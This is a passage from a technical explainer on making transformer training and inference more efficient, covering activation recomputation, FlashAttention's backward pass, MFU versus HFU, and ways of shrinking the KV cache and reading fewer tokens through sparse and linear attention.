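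bytes per layer = s × h × (34 + 5as/h)

The 34 covers the inputs to the weight matrices and other results that grow in proportion to the length of the text. The second term comes from plain attention, which stores 5 bytes per head for every pair of tokens: the softmax output, a copy of it after dropout (a training technique that randomly sets values to zero) and the mask that records which values were removed.

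For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, the second term is 80, so attention accounts for 70% of the total. Rebuilding these activations from the queries, keys and values takes little computation, so selective recomputation discards them and keeps the rest. The table applies the formula to one sequence of 2,048 tokens and all 96 of GPT-3's layers.

| What the program recomputes | Memory for activations | Extra FLOPs |
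|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 275 GB | None |
| Attention only | 82 GB | 1–3% |
| Every layer | 5 GB | About 33% |

Korthikanti and colleagues estimate that selective recomputation adds 2.7% to the arithmetic. Counting the two matrix multiplications that the program repeats gives only 0.9%, so their figure is probably too high.

An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory, which must also hold the weights and optimiser state, so developers still have to divide the activations among several GPUs. When GPUs shared a layer through tensor parallelism, each kept a full copy of some activations. "Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" introduced sequence parallelism, which gives each GPU only its share of the tokens for these parts of the layer. Combined with selective recomputation, this cut activation memory to a fifth.

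Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism also removed most of the delay. One layer of a 22-billion-parameter model took 19.6 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes without recomputation and 27.2 milliseconds with full recomputation, an overhead of 39%. Selective recomputation lowered the overhead to 7%, and adding sequence parallelism lowered it to 4%. For models with 530 billion and one trillion parameters, the two techniques together lowered it from 36% to 2%.

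On 2,240 A100s, the 530-billion-parameter model's MFU (model FLOPs utilization) rose from 42.1% to 54.2%, making training 29% faster. Part of this gain came from sequence parallelism, which freed enough memory to make full recomputation unnecessary.

### The backward pass of FlashAttention

Dao and colleagues describe FlashAttention's recomputation as a form of selective checkpointing, but the rebuilt attention weights never leave the chip.

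In the 8-billion-parameter example, the saved softmax statistics, m and ℓ, take up about 2 MB for one layer and 8,192 tokens, compared with 4.3 GB for the matrix of scores. During the backward pass, the kernel loads a tile of queries and a tile of keys, multiplies them to get the scores S again, and recovers the weight that query i gives to key j:

Pᵢⱼ = e^(Sᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / ℓᵢ

Because m and ℓ already cover the whole row, the kernel can compute the final weight without rerunning the online softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 3, 4 and 2, m was 4 and ℓ was 1.553, so the weight for the score of 3 is e⁻¹ / 1.553 = 0.237, as before.

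With P available, the kernel can compute all the gradients. Writing dX for the gradient of any matrix X, and leaving out the constant √d, the steps are:

1. dV = PᵀdO, where O is the attention output.
2. dP = dO Vᵀ.
3. dSᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ × (dPᵢⱼ − Dᵢ).
4. dQ = dS K and dK = dSᵀQ.

The term Dᵢ is the sum of Pᵢⱼ × dPᵢⱼ over all the keys. It appears because softmax weights must add up to one, so raising one score lowers every other weight. The sum equals the dot product of row i of dO with row i of O, two short vectors that the kernel can load easily. Calculating the sum directly would require the whole row at once, which tiling is meant to avoid.

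In the example, the values were 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the output was 27.86. If the output's gradient is 1, D is also 27.86, and the gradient for the score of 3 is 0.237 × (20 − 27.86) = −1.86. The gradient is negative because a higher score would shift weight towards 20, which is below the current average.

Plain attention uses two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. FlashAttention adds a seventh to rebuild the scores, which should increase the arithmetic by about a sixth. The full figures from the GPT-2 measurement mentioned earlier show a slightly smaller increase:

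| | Plain attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 13% more |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 89% less |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 82% less |

The FLOP counts are far lower than the standard formulas give for the stated batch size, so their ratio is more informative than their absolute values. The kernel is faster despite the extra arithmetic because recomputing the matrix takes less time than reading a stored copy from HBM.

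Recomputation doesn't produce this speedup by itself. Rabe and Staats's earlier method also avoided storing the full matrix and applied ordinary checkpointing in the backward pass. It used much less memory than plain attention but ran at about the same speed or slightly slower. Dao and colleagues explain that Rabe and Staats designed their method to reduce how much data is in memory at any one time, while FlashAttention was designed to reduce how much data moves.

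### Hardware and model FLOP utilisation

Unlike MFU, hardware FLOP utilisation, or HFU, includes recomputed work:

HFU = FLOPs performed per second / peak FLOP/s

One training run can be more efficient than another by one measure and less efficient by the other. Korthikanti and colleagues timed a training step of the 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s. By their formula, the step requires about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Full recomputation adds a third to this, and the HFU in the first column includes that extra computation.

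| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs required | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| FLOPs performed | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time per step | 49.05 seconds | 37.83 seconds |
| MFU | 43% | 56% |
| HFU | 58% | 57% |

The slower run has slightly higher hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) because its chips were just as busy, even though a quarter of their work only repeated earlier calculations. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is 30% higher in the faster run, in line with the increase in steps the cluster completes per hour, so MFU is the better guide to how long a run will take.

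Official definitions of training compute, like MFU, exclude recomputation. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, recommends leaving it out because the extra operations save memory without making the model more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exempt recomputed activations from the compute that developers must estimate for the thresholds in the EU's AI Act.

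Developers can still overstate compute when they estimate it from hardware records. The European Commission allows them to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the average utilisation. If a developer that recomputes every layer uses HFU instead of MFU for the utilisation, the result is a third too high. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, and this mistake alone causes an error of 25% of that figure.

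FLOP counts of either kind also fail to show the gain from FlashAttention. The count of operations performed is 13% higher than for plain attention, and the count of operations required is the same for both. Only measurements of running time or hardware cost show that FlashAttention is faster and cheaper.

### Choosing what to recompute

Memory remains scarce in training runs. *TapeSAC* (2026) explains that checkpointing is still necessary even when developers combine every common way of dividing a model among GPUs. But the best activations to recompute have changed, partly because texts have become longer.

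At 2,048 tokens, repeating attention took little compute. But *NSP* (2026), which describes a system for training on texts of very different lengths, warns that at long contexts attention takes much more compute to repeat than most other parts of a layer. In the 8-billion-parameter example, repeating the forward pass's attention step adds about 4% to training FLOPs at 8,192 tokens and 23% at 131,072. A program that checkpoints whole layers and uses FlashAttention computes the attention scores three times: in the original forward pass, in the repeated one, and inside the backward kernel. Saving the attention output and the softmax statistics avoids the second computation.

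Developers want to choose separately for each tensor (an array of numbers the model computes) whether to store it or recompute it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a tool for this, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A developer writes the forward pass as usual and marks the tensors to discard. The software traces the computation, finds the smallest set of operations that can rebuild each marked tensor, and inserts them just before the backward pass uses the result. Writing a layer's backward pass by hand gives the same control but takes much more programming.

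DeepSeek-V4 also widens the connections that carry information between layers, which increases activation memory. To limit this increase, DeepSeek recomputes most of the states between layers but stores the results of compute-heavy operations. Together with fused kernels and better scheduling, this kept the added time to 6.7% of a pipeline stage, the part of the training step that one group of GPUs handles. *TapeSAC* automates the choice between storing and recomputing by searching for the set of tensors that requires the least recomputation for a given amount of memory.

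A more radical option is to recompute activations only approximately. In *Know What You Need*, Ahmed and Oyallon (2026) use information from the first forward pass to select the most important components of a layer and recompute only those. In a 488-million-parameter model, recomputing two thirds of the components raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.2% when they applied the method to attention layers and by 2.5% when they also applied it to feed-forward layers. Ordinary checkpointing avoids this loss of quality because it recomputes the activations exactly. It is unclear whether the saving from approximate recomputation would justify the loss in a much larger model.

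### Replaying tokens to restore a cache

Recomputation can also replace storage after training. When a user continues a long conversation, the provider can reload the keys and values of the earlier text from disk instead of processing it again. DeepSeek's models combine attention to the whole text with sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 128 tokens. In DeepSeek-V4, the sliding-window entries filled nearly half of this disk storage, even though users rarely needed them for more than a few minutes.

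Rebuilding these entries exactly takes a lot of computation. A token's keys and values in one layer depend on up to 128 tokens in the layer below, and each of those depends on earlier tokens in the layer below that. The number of tokens to process is therefore the 128-token window length times the number of layers, or 5,504 for the 43-layer version of DeepSeek-V4. The company found that this was too much computation for its live service.

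*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) introduces SWA Bounded Replay, which reduces computation by reprocessing only the last 128 tokens of the stored text. In the sliding-window layers, these tokens can't attend to anything before those 128, so the first attends only to itself, the second to itself and the first, and so on. The model keeps access to the earlier conversation because the keys and values for attention to the whole text are still stored.

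The rebuilt entries are approximate, and later results can depend slightly on where the stored text ended. DeepSeek reports that this barely affects the quality of answers. It now keeps sliding-window entries in ordinary server memory for a few minutes and rebuilds them by replay if they are gone when the user returns. This change nearly halves the long-term cache, and compressing the remaining entries reduces it to about an eighth of its earlier size.

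DeepSeek also uses replay to shorten prefill. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers derive their keys and values for the whole text from information supplied by the first 20, so most of the prompt can skip the upper layers. However, those layers still need sliding-window entries before the model can write its answer. Calculating the entries exactly would require running the last 2,560 tokens through the upper layers, while replay runs only 128. This shortcut cuts prefill computation by nearly half. DeepSeek simulates it during the later stages of training so that the model can adapt to the approximate entries.

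## Shrinking the KV cache

DeepSeek's replay method saves space on disks and in server memory. While a model is writing, though, the keys and values it rereads for every new token have to stay in the GPU's HBM, where space is much scarcer. In a standard transformer, each token of text adds this much to the cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is for keys and values, and KV heads are the heads with their own keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a head size of 128 and 32 query heads, but only 8 KV heads, because each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. With 16-bit numbers, which take up 2 bytes each, a token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, so a full context of 131,072 tokens needs the 16 GiB mentioned earlier. Some methods extend such models to a million tokens. Wang and Wang put the cache for a single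 request of that length at 125 GiB, which is more than an H100 can hold.

### Why a smaller cache speeds up decoding

Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, expressed the memory bottleneck of decoding as a ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic, for a model of width d that is writing b texts of n tokens at once. Apart from constant factors, it is:

n/d + 1/b

A larger batch shrinks the second term, which comes from the weights, but not the first, which comes from the keys and values. Once n is close to d, the ratio of numbers moved to operations is near 1, but the chips can do around a hundred operations in the time it takes to move one number.

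A smaller cache reduces the first term and leaves room for a larger batch, which reduces the second. The table shows the estimated combined effect for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, with 32,768 tokens per user. The estimates assume that weights and caches can fill all 80 GB of memory and that reading them is the only limit on speed.

| KV heads | Bits per number | Cache per user | Users at once | Tokens per second, all users |
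|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 17.2 GB | 3 | 150 |
| 8 | 16 | 4.3 GB | 14 | 620 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.1 GB | 29 | 1,240 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.5 GB | 119 | 5,000 |

In every row, the GPU reads nearly all its memory at each step, which takes 20 to 24 milliseconds. Each user therefore waits about as long for a token as before, but the number of users grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the cache. Real servers gain less because they also need memory for other purposes and lose time to scheduling and communication.

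### Sharing keys and values between heads

Shazeer's solution was multi-query attention, in which the heads of a layer keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. With h heads, this divides the n/d term by h.

He tested it on a translation model with eight heads and 211 million parameters, using Google's TPU chips. Decoder time fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, a factor of 12. Training time fell only from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token, because reading keys and values is mainly a bottleneck in decoding. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5 on the main development test.

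A second experiment, on language modelling, compared multi-query attention with other ways of making the cache eight times smaller. Shazeer widened the feed-forward layers of the smaller-cache models so that each had 192 million parameters.

| Design | Query heads | KV heads | Head size | Numbers cached per token and layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 8 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 29.9 |
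| Multi-query | 8 | 1 | 128 | 256 | 30.2 |
| Narrow heads | 8 | 8 | 16 | 256 | 30.9 |
| Single head | 1 | 1 | 128 | 256 | 31.2 |

Lower perplexity is better, and sharing one full-sized set of keys and values raised it much less than shrinking the heads or removing them. But it still raised perplexity somewhat, so judged by training compute alone, multi-query attention would look slightly worse than standard multi-head attention.

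Grouped-query attention, from *GQA* (2023), is a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B uses it, with eight groups of four query heads. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes the loss of quality from both kinds of sharing to the parameters they remove. That can't be the whole explanation, since Shazeer added the same number of parameters elsewhere and still saw a small loss.

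### Latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention gives every head its own keys and values again but stores them in compressed form. If x is a token's vector, the model first multiplies it by a matrix D to get a much shorter vector c, called the latent. Each head h then has two matrices that expand the latent into a key and a value:

c = D x

kₕ = Uₕ c

vₕ = Wₕ c

The cache only needs to hold c. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has an independent matrix that turns x into a key, but here that matrix is the product UₕD. If c has 512 numbers, the key and value matrices of all the heads stacked together have a rank of at most 512, so all the information the heads receive about an earlier token has to pass through those 512 numbers.

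During decoding, the program doesn't have to rebuild the keys, because it can move the expansion to the query:

q · (Uₕ c) = (Uₕᵀ q) · c

The model multiplies each new query by Uₕᵀ once and compares the result with the stored latents. A similar rearrangement works for the values. The dot products are longer than with ordinary keys, so the method does more arithmetic but moves less data from memory, which helps when the chip would otherwise be waiting for data. The rearrangement doesn't work for position information, because the model adds it by rotating each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The cache therefore also holds a short key for positions, which all heads share.

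DeepSeek-V3, one of the models whose decoding speed *LIMINAL* (2025) analyses, caches a latent of 512 numbers and a position key of 64 for each token in each layer. The total is 576, compared with 2,048 for grouped-query attention with eight KV heads of size 128. Over 61 layers at 16 bits, the cache takes 70,272 bytes per token, about half as much as Llama 3.1 8B's, even though DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters.

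### Sharing across layers

Neighbouring layers can also share keys and values. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, only 4 of the 40 layers produce entries that cover the whole text. The bottom two layers use only a sliding window. The next 18 form three groups of six. In each group, the first layer computes the entries and the other five reuse them. The top 20 layers all share one set. Every layer still computes its own queries and keeps its own window of recent tokens, so layers with the same entries can use them differently.

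In *HySparse2*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a related design at the Chinese company Xiaomi. They trained three models on the same data, each with 80 billion parameters and 49 layers. At a million tokens, their baseline, which mixes full and sliding-window attention, needs a cache of 12.09 GB. An earlier design called HySparse needs 6.72 GB, and HySparse2 needs 2.69 GB. By the cache formula, the whole drop to 6.72 GB comes from using five layers with full attention instead of nine. The other layers in HySparse either reuse entries from those five or read only a short window. HySparse2 keeps the same five layers but replaces their four KV heads with one larger one, which accounts for the further drop to 2.69 GB.

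HySparse2 scored 49.8 on NoLiMa, a test of finding information in long texts, compared with 30.1 for the baseline. It did slightly worse on some general tests, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where it scored 61.9 against 64.4. These results show that a model trained with a much smaller cache can be better at long texts, but they don't isolate the effect of the cache, because HySparse2 also changed how the model selects tokens. Wei and colleagues had less success with simply using fewer full-attention layers. They kept nine in the baseline because accuracy fell significantly with fewer.

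### Lower precision

Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. Since 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, a group of neighbouring numbers shares a scale, which stretches those values to fit the group. The scales take up space too, so the true cost is:

bits per number = bits per value + bits per scale / group size

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores its main cache in a 4-bit format whose positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which averages 4.5 bits per number. If a group's scale is 0.5, the largest number the group can represent is 3. To store 1.2 in that group, the model divides it by 0.5 to get 2.4 and rounds to 2, the nearest available value. Multiplying by the scale then gives 1.0 when the model reads the number back.

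| Cache of Llama 3.1 8B | Bytes per token | At 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 131,072 | 16 GiB |
| 8-bit, without scales | 65,536 | 8 GiB |
| 4-bit, with an 8-bit scale per 16 numbers | 36,864 | 4.5 GiB |
| 2-bit, with an 8-bit scale per 16 numbers | 20,480 | 2.5 GiB |

Outliers are a problem here, as in FP8 attention. Wang and Wang found that the keys of Llama 3.1 8B have outliers in the same few components for almost every token, while the values show no such pattern. A format that ignores these components when grouping numbers will therefore tend to round keys badly.

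DeepSeek limited the damage from rounding by simulating it during the later stages of training, so that the model could adapt, and reports only marginal losses. It kept the sliding-window entries at 8 bits because they were more sensitive. The program converts the 4-bit numbers back to a more precise format before computing attention, so 4-bit storage reduces memory use and memory traffic but not arithmetic.

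A 2-bit number can take only four values. In *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks*, Bocharnikov, Ermakov and colleagues (2026) keep 1-bit or 2-bit copies of the keys on the GPU and use them only to work out which tokens matter for the current query. Their method then fetches 4-bit versions of those tokens from the server's ordinary memory.

### Discarding stored tokens

Eviction deletes the keys and values of tokens that the model seems unlikely to need. A typical rule keeps the most recent tokens, the first few tokens (which often attract a lot of attention whatever they contain) and those that have received the most attention so far. If the rule keeps a fixed number of tokens, the cache stops growing once it reaches that number.

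Choosing which entries to drop from the KV cache is difficult because later queries may need tokens that earlier ones ignored. *REFINEKV* (Lian, Zhai and Liu, 2026) found that each query needed an average of 17.6% of the cache to cover 90% of its attention weight, but different queries needed different entries, and together they used 96.4%. The gap between the two figures remained large when Lian and colleagues left out each query's 64 most recent tokens, so it wasn't just a result of queries attending to nearby tokens.

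Their own method keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it. It divides the text into clusters and stores an average key and value for each. For every query, it estimates how much error using a cluster's average would cause, and reads the individual entries only where that error would be too large. Attention became up to 7.6 times as fast, and decoding overall up to 1.66 times as fast. The method doesn't make room for more users, though, because every entry stays in memory.

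Wang and Wang delete individual numbers instead of whole tokens. In the less important blocks of the cache, they keep the two largest of every four numbers, a pattern that recent GPUs can process at up to twice the normal speed. Each of these blocks shrinks to 56% of its original size, including the record of which numbers remain. The method could make attention 1.71 times as fast during decoding without a significant drop in quality.

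### DeepSeek's caches from 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek's models show how much these methods can shrink the cache when combined. DeepSeek (2023) uploaded its first large model, with 67 billion parameters, on 29 November 2023. According to DeepSeek, the model already used grouped-query attention. *deepseek 1*, a blogger's notes on the model, lists 95 layers, 8 KV heads, 64 query heads and a width of 8,192. Each head therefore has a size of 8,192 / 64 = 128, and the cache needs 2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes per token.

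| Model | Year | Bytes per token | Reduction since V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 67B | 2023 | 389,120 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 70,272 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | about 3,600 | about 110 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 890 | 437 |

V1 accepted only 4,096 tokens, and a text of that length filled 1.6 GB. With V4.1-Flash, a million tokens fill about 0.9 GB.

The 437-fold reduction is the product of several smaller ones, which follow from the published dimensions of the two models:

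| Quantity | V1 | V4.1-Flash | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Layers that produce entries for the whole text | All | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Entries per token in those layers, on average | 1 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| Numbers per entry | 2,048 | 640 | 3.2 |
| Bits per number, including scales | 16 | 4.45 | 3.6 |

The third row reflects the merging of neighbouring tokens in the lower half of the model, which DeepSeek-V4 introduced. The 640 numbers are a 512-number latent and a 128-number key that the model uses to select tokens. Sharing across layers contributed the most to the reduction. Using fewer layers is more a change in the model's shape than an advance in cache compression, and without it the reduction would be 184-fold.

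From November 2023 to September 2026 is about 2.8 years, so the yearly rate is:

437^(1/2.8) ≈ 8.8

On average, the cache per token shrank almost ninefold each year, or by half every four months. If V1 had had as few layers as V4.1-Flash, the cache would have shrunk 6.4-fold each year.

These rates describe one developer that has made small caches a priority, and they depend heavily on which models are compared. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter V1 model used ordinary multi-head attention and needed 491,520 bytes of cache per token, more than the 67-billion-parameter version. Using the smaller model as the starting point would make the reduction 552-fold. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens the Flash model needs 7% of the cache of its predecessor V3.2, while the larger Pro model needs 10%, so cache size would fall more slowly in a series that ended with Pro.

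The figure of 890 bytes also covers only the global cache, which grows with the text. It excludes the sliding-window entries, which take up a fixed amount of memory. That amount hardly matters at a million tokens but can exceed the global cache in a short conversation. A cache 437 times smaller doesn't make tokens 437 times cheaper, since the provider still pays to read the weights and do the arithmetic.

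### The cost in quality

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash on most benchmarks despite its smaller cache. This is weak evidence about how the compression affects performance, because the newer model also has almost twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. DeepSeek saw no systematic loss in its own tests, but it warns that the model may select the wrong entries in untested situations.

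Tests that compress an existing model give a clearer comparison, and their results depend on the task. Bocharnikov and colleagues found that developers had tested methods for moving the cache to ordinary memory almost entirely on tasks where the answer depends on one or two facts in a long text. Bocharnikov's team built a harder test, Text2JSON, from 500 texts averaging 20,000 tokens. The model must turn each text into a structured list of 3 to 20 records, such as products with their specifications. The task is intellectually easy but requires looking up many details.

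On such tasks, methods that had seemed to barely reduce accuracy reduced it a lot. One of them, ShadowKV, uses a low-rank projection to compress the keys of each layer from 1,024 numbers per token to 160. With these keys, versions of Llama and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, could not match the accuracy of full attention even when they read ten times as many tokens as ShadowKV normally would. Raising the rank from 160 to 512 worked better, but 8-bit numbers would have saved more memory than a projection of that rank. Replacing the projection with 4-bit quantisation gave a better balance of memory and accuracy.

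Latent attention also relies on a low-rank projection, and DeepSeek has used it in very capable models. The difference is probably that DeepSeek trained those models with this constraint from the start, whereas ShadowKV imposes it on a model trained without it.

Bocharnikov and colleagues also found errors in how these methods choose tokens. ShadowKV decides whether to fetch each group of eight neighbouring tokens based on the average of their keys. It normally fetches 1.56% of the tokens, but with uncompressed keys the models needed 5–10% to come close to full accuracy. Selecting tokens by their exact attention scores worked better, so much of the problem came from the averaging. Partly because of such risks, providers commonly quantise their caches but seldom evict tokens.

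Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, explain mathematically why eviction is risky. They consider any method that replaces a cache with K weighted entries, and measure the error as the average squared difference between the attention outputs before and after compression. The risk is the error of the best possible method on the cache and queries that suit it least:

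risk(K) = min over methods, max over caches and queries, of E‖output from full cache − output from K entries‖²

If attention is sharp enough to pick out single tokens, no method that lacks information about future queries can guarantee that its error shrinks faster, as it keeps more entries, than the error of a random sample. The squared error of a random sample of K entries shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so halving the typical error takes four times as many entries. Redundancy in the text doesn't help, because which differences between tokens matter depends on the future queries.

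Much better guarantees are possible with information about future queries. A small cache is enough if nearly all queries attend to a few distinctive tokens, but even a well-informed method needs a large one if they are spread over many unrelated tokens. This matches the experiments, in which models with compressed caches did well at finding a single fact and badly at extracting a long list. It also suggests that eviction is safer when the user's question is already in the prompt than in an open-ended conversation, where the next question could be about any part of the text.

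The theorem covers the worst case, and Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge that real caches often contain a lot of redundancy, which practical methods exploit. The theorem also applies only to reducing the number of entries. Quantisation keeps an approximate copy of every token, so a later query can still find a detail that nothing in the text had marked as important.

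## Reading fewer tokens: sparse, sliding-window and linear attention

Most methods that shrink the KV cache make each stored entry smaller, but under full attention a token at position t still reads t entries, so the work for a text of N tokens grows with N². Sparse attention can avoid this by reading only some of the entries, and linear attention can avoid it by replacing them with a fixed-size summary. The table shows how many entries one token reads in one layer, for typical settings.

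| Method | At 4,096 tokens | At 131,072 | At 1,048,576 | Growth over a whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 4,096 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | N² |
| Sliding window of 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | N |
| Fixed pattern with steps of √N | 128 | 724 | 2,048 | N√N |
| Learned selection of 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | N, plus the cost of selecting |
| Linear attention | One fixed state | One fixed state | One fixed state | N |

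### Sliding windows and fixed patterns

With a sliding window, each token reads only the w most recent tokens. Information can still travel about n × w tokens through n layers, but details can get lost on the way, so developers usually keep full attention in some layers. Google's Gemma 3 uses a 1,024-token window in five of every six layers and full attention in the sixth.

The remaining full layers limit the saving to a factor of six, however long the text. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Sparse Frontier* that at 64,000 tokens, attention accounts for 42% of prefill FLOPs in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compared with 76% in a Qwen 2.5 model of similar size that has full attention in every layer. At 128,000 tokens, Gemma's share rises to 54%.

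Rewon Child and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a fixed sparse pattern in 2019. One head reads the last √N tokens, and another reads every √N-th token before the current one. Each reads about √N tokens, so the work for the whole text grows with N√N. Information from any earlier token can reach the current one in two steps. It first moves to a position at most √N tokens later, and the second head reads it from there. The pattern's weakness is that it is the same for every text, so a token that matters is usually available only indirectly. Nawrot and colleagues did not test fixed patterns because earlier work had found them consistently worse than patterns that depend on the content.

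### Linear attention and its fixed-size state

Softmax attention has to keep every key because it can't compute the exponential of a query-key product before the query arrives. Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a function that transforms each vector separately. The output for token t becomes:

oₜ = Σ (φ(qₜ) · φ(kₛ)) vₛ / Σ (φ(qₜ) · φ(kₛ))

Both sums run over all tokens s up to t. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sums. The rest is a running total, which the model updates once per token:

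Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ) vₜᵀ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

oₜ = Sₜᵀ φ(qₜ) / (zₜ · φ(qₜ))

For vectors of length d, S is a d × d matrix and z has d numbers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a head is equivalent to a recurrent neural network with a memory of d² + d numbers. Recurrent networks are an older type of model that reads a text one token at a time. For d = 128, the memory holds 16,512 numbers, about as many as the keys and values of 65 tokens in an ordinary head. Updating and reading S takes roughly 4d² FLOPs, the same as full attention over 128 tokens. Beyond 128 tokens, linear attention does less arithmetic than full attention, and the amount per token stays constant as the text gets longer.

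Linear attention loses exact recall. Suppose keys have two components, values are single numbers, φ changes nothing, and the model leaves out the division by z, as many recent versions do. The model stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and 20 under (0, 1), which gives S = (10, 20). A query of (1, 0) correctly returns 10. The model then stores 30 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which changes S to (28, 44), and the same query now returns 28. At most d keys can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so some keys must interfere once a text has more than d tokens. Full attention stores the three entries separately and can put nearly all its weight on one of them.

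Newer designs use the delta rule to reduce this interference. Before writing a value, the model looks up what the state already returns for that key and stores only the difference. In the example, the state (10, 20) returns 22 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so the model adds 8 instead of 30, and S becomes (14.8, 26.4). The new key then returns exactly 30. The query (1, 0) returns 14.8, which is still wrong but much closer to the correct value of 10.

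The Chinese company Moonshot combines the delta rule with controlled forgetting in Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*:

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

Here β sets how strongly the model overwrites old content, and α contains a separate forgetting rate for each component of the key, whereas Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method, has one rate per head. These gates help the model use its limited memory well without enlarging it.

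### Hybrids in Kimi Linear and Qwen

Large models combine linear layers with some full-attention layers because of the recall problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares different ratios of the two across 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. Language modelling performance hardly changed with the share of linear layers. Recall improved significantly with more full attention, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full-attention layer. The paper recommends using three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer.

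A model can lose recall while its average prediction error stays almost the same, because most tokens are predictable from nearby text or general knowledge and only a few depend on an exact detail from much earlier. An efficiency estimate based only on average error would therefore understate how much recall a model loses with linear attention.

Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), 20 of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 7 use DeepSeek's latent attention over the whole text. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with latent attention in every layer, using an identical recipe. Kimi Linear outperformed that model on every task they evaluated, needed up to 75% less KV cache and generated up to six times as many tokens per second with a context of a million tokens.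 The cache saving follows almost directly from the mix of layers, since only about a quarter of them have a cache that grows with the text.

This is better evidence than a comparison between successive products, which usually also differ in data and size. However, Moonshot tested its own design, and a model with 3 billion active parameters is small by current standards.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses the same ratio, with three layers of Gated DeltaNet followed by one of full attention. That ratio is within the range that *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* recommends, and Gated DeltaNet is one of the two linear methods the paper favours. Qwen3.8 keeps the linear layers. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also adds an indexer, a small component that selects which blocks of the text the main attention reads. It works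 much like the indexer that DeepSeek introduced in 2025.

### Native Sparse Attention

DeepSeek chose to keep an entry for every token and learn which ones to read. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, trained a model this way from the beginning of pretraining. Each query uses three sources:

1. Summaries of the whole text. Each covers 32 tokens, and a new one starts every 16 tokens.
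2. The 16 blocks of 64 tokens that look most relevant, judging by the query's attention to the summaries. The model reads these blocks in full.
3. A sliding window over the last 512 tokens.

The model then adds up the three results with learned weights. For a text of 65,536 tokens, a query reads 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, for a total of 5,632. Full attention would read 11.6 times as many, and Yuan and colleagues give 11.6 as the maximum speedup for attention in decoding, where reading memory is the bottleneck. At this length, their training kernels were up to 9 times as fast in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass.

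Selecting whole blocks is important for these speeds because fused kernels process tiles, and Nawrot and colleagues explain that scattered single tokens fit those tiles poorly.

In DeepSeek's tests, the sparse model matched or exceeded a full-attention model on general, long-context and reasoning benchmarks. One possible reason is that a model trained with sparse attention from the start can learn to put information in tokens that the selection step will pick. Methods that make an existing model sparse don't have this advantage.

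### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek used a simpler method in its next large model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects single tokens instead of blocks. A lightweight indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

Iₜ,ₛ = Σⱼ wₜ,ⱼ × ReLU(qₜ,ⱼ · kₛ)

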